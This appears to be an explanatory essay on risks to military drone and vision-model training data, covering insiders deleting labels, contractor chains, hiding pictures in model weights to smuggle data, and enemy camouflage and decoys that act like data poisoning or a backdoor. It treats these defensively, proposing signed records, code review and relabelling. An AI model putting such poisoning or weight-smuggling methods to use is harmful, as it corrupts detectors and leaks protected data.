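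Someone who can edit the finished database is more dangerous than any single labeller, because they could delete all the boxes around the marked vehicles at once. The signed change records that NSA recommends would help investigators find out who did it. A second person could also compare a sample of the stored labels with fresh ones.

When a dataset's owner hires contractors, the data may be labelled by people the owner never meets. The Pentagon hired Google, which passed images to a company whose workers neither of them knew. Scale AI, another labelling company, then worked on Maven for four years before Enabled Intelligence won the Sequoia contract. If Maven's developers still train on the older labels, strict rules for Enabled Intelligence's staff don't make those labels any more trustworthy.

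Enabled Intelligence uses no foreign contractors, according to its company page, *Enabled's expert team and innovative AI tools*. But it works with other American firms, including BAE Systems' US subsidiary on Sequoia. ExecutiveBiz reports that in August 2026 Enabled Intelligence also announced a national-security subcontract with the AI company Seekr. Each additional company that handles the labels creates another opportunity for someone to copy or change them, though nothing suggests misconduct by any of these companies.

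Ukraine screens the companies that use Avengers Labs. Delo.ua's *Украинские разработчики получили доступ к платформе Avengers Labs для обучения ШИ-дронам* reports that Ukrainian applicants must not have ties to Russia, own a business there, be under sanctions, or operate in occupied territory. Such checks matter even though nobody can download the dataset, because a dishonest company could write training code that hides compressed pictures in the model's weights. A 50-megabyte weights file has room for at most 500 pictures of 100 kilobytes each, a tiny share of the dataset's 5 million, but a few could be enough to reveal how well a new infrared camera works. The platform's operators can make this harder by reviewing the code before they run it.

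### Footage that an opponent can stage

When an army trains a vision model on images of its enemy, the enemy can influence the dataset. Russia may have put tyres on its bombers to confuse existing software. In principle, a similar trick could also affect software still in training.

If labellers miss 60 of 100 tanks hidden under a new type of camouflage net, the detector is trained to treat those 60 as background and the other 40 as tanks. These contradictory examples will probably make it give such tanks low scores. The effect resembles that of the T-shirt backdoor, but the opponent needs no access to the data or the labellers.

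A decoy can cause the reverse error. If labellers mark a wooden tank as "tank", the detector learns to report wooden tanks as real ones. A single decoy hardly matters among 5 million frames, but hundreds of similar ones could.

No public evidence shows that Russia has deliberately influenced the training data in Avengers Labs. Camouflage and decoys would have these effects even if the soldiers were only trying to deceive a human pilot. The ministry can correct some of the errors later by having labellers add the missing boxes to old frames when another source reveals what was under a net.

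### Ageing images and labels

Drone designs in Ukraine change every six weeks, according to cUAS Hub, a website about defence against drones. If the 5 million frames had arrived evenly over four years, only about 3 per cent would date from the most recent six weeks. A detector could do very well on the dataset as a whole and still miss many of the newest drones.

Age matters less for objects that change slowly. A tank looks much the same from above as it did in 2022 unless its crew has covered it, so the older frames are still worth keeping. Instead of discarding them, developers can sample recent frames more often. If they sample each of the newest 3 per cent of frames ten times as often as each of the rest, those frames make up nearly a quarter of the training examples.

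Ukraine regularly adds new data (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*), but companies on the platform receive it after a delay meant to protect soldiers. The announcements don't give the length of the delay. In a six-week design cycle, a three-week delay would make a company miss half the cycle, and a six-week delay would mean it always trained on the previous generation.

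The test set also goes out of date. If developers keep testing on frames from 2024, the score can stay the same while performance at the front gets worse. It is better to test on footage from the last few weeks that the model hasn't trained on, and to replace that footage regularly.

Sequoia's seven-year term allows for repeated labelling. Washington Technology's *WT 360* (2026) describes Enabled Intelligence's work as relying on continuous training and retraining of models. For retraining to help, users have to report mistakes to the people who order new labels. A 2026 Pentagon memo may have made this harder. DefenseScoop (2026) reports that it directed NGA to transfer the Maven Smart System, the software in which commanders see Maven's results, to the Pentagon's AI office by the end of September. If the transfer went as planned, reports of missed objects now have to pass from one organisation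 to another.

A label can also become wrong when the picture hardly changes. In 2026 a US missile strike killed children at an elementary school in Minab, Iran. CNN concluded that the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated classification of the school as a military target was at least partly to blame, according to a Guardian report cited by Poulson. The reported error was in a target record, and there is no indication that a detector misread an image. Training labels for buildings can go out of date in the same way, because a former barracks may look the same from above after it becomes a school. Relabelling from the same satellite picture would repeat the mistake, so someone has to check the building's current use in a different source and record the date of that check beside the label.
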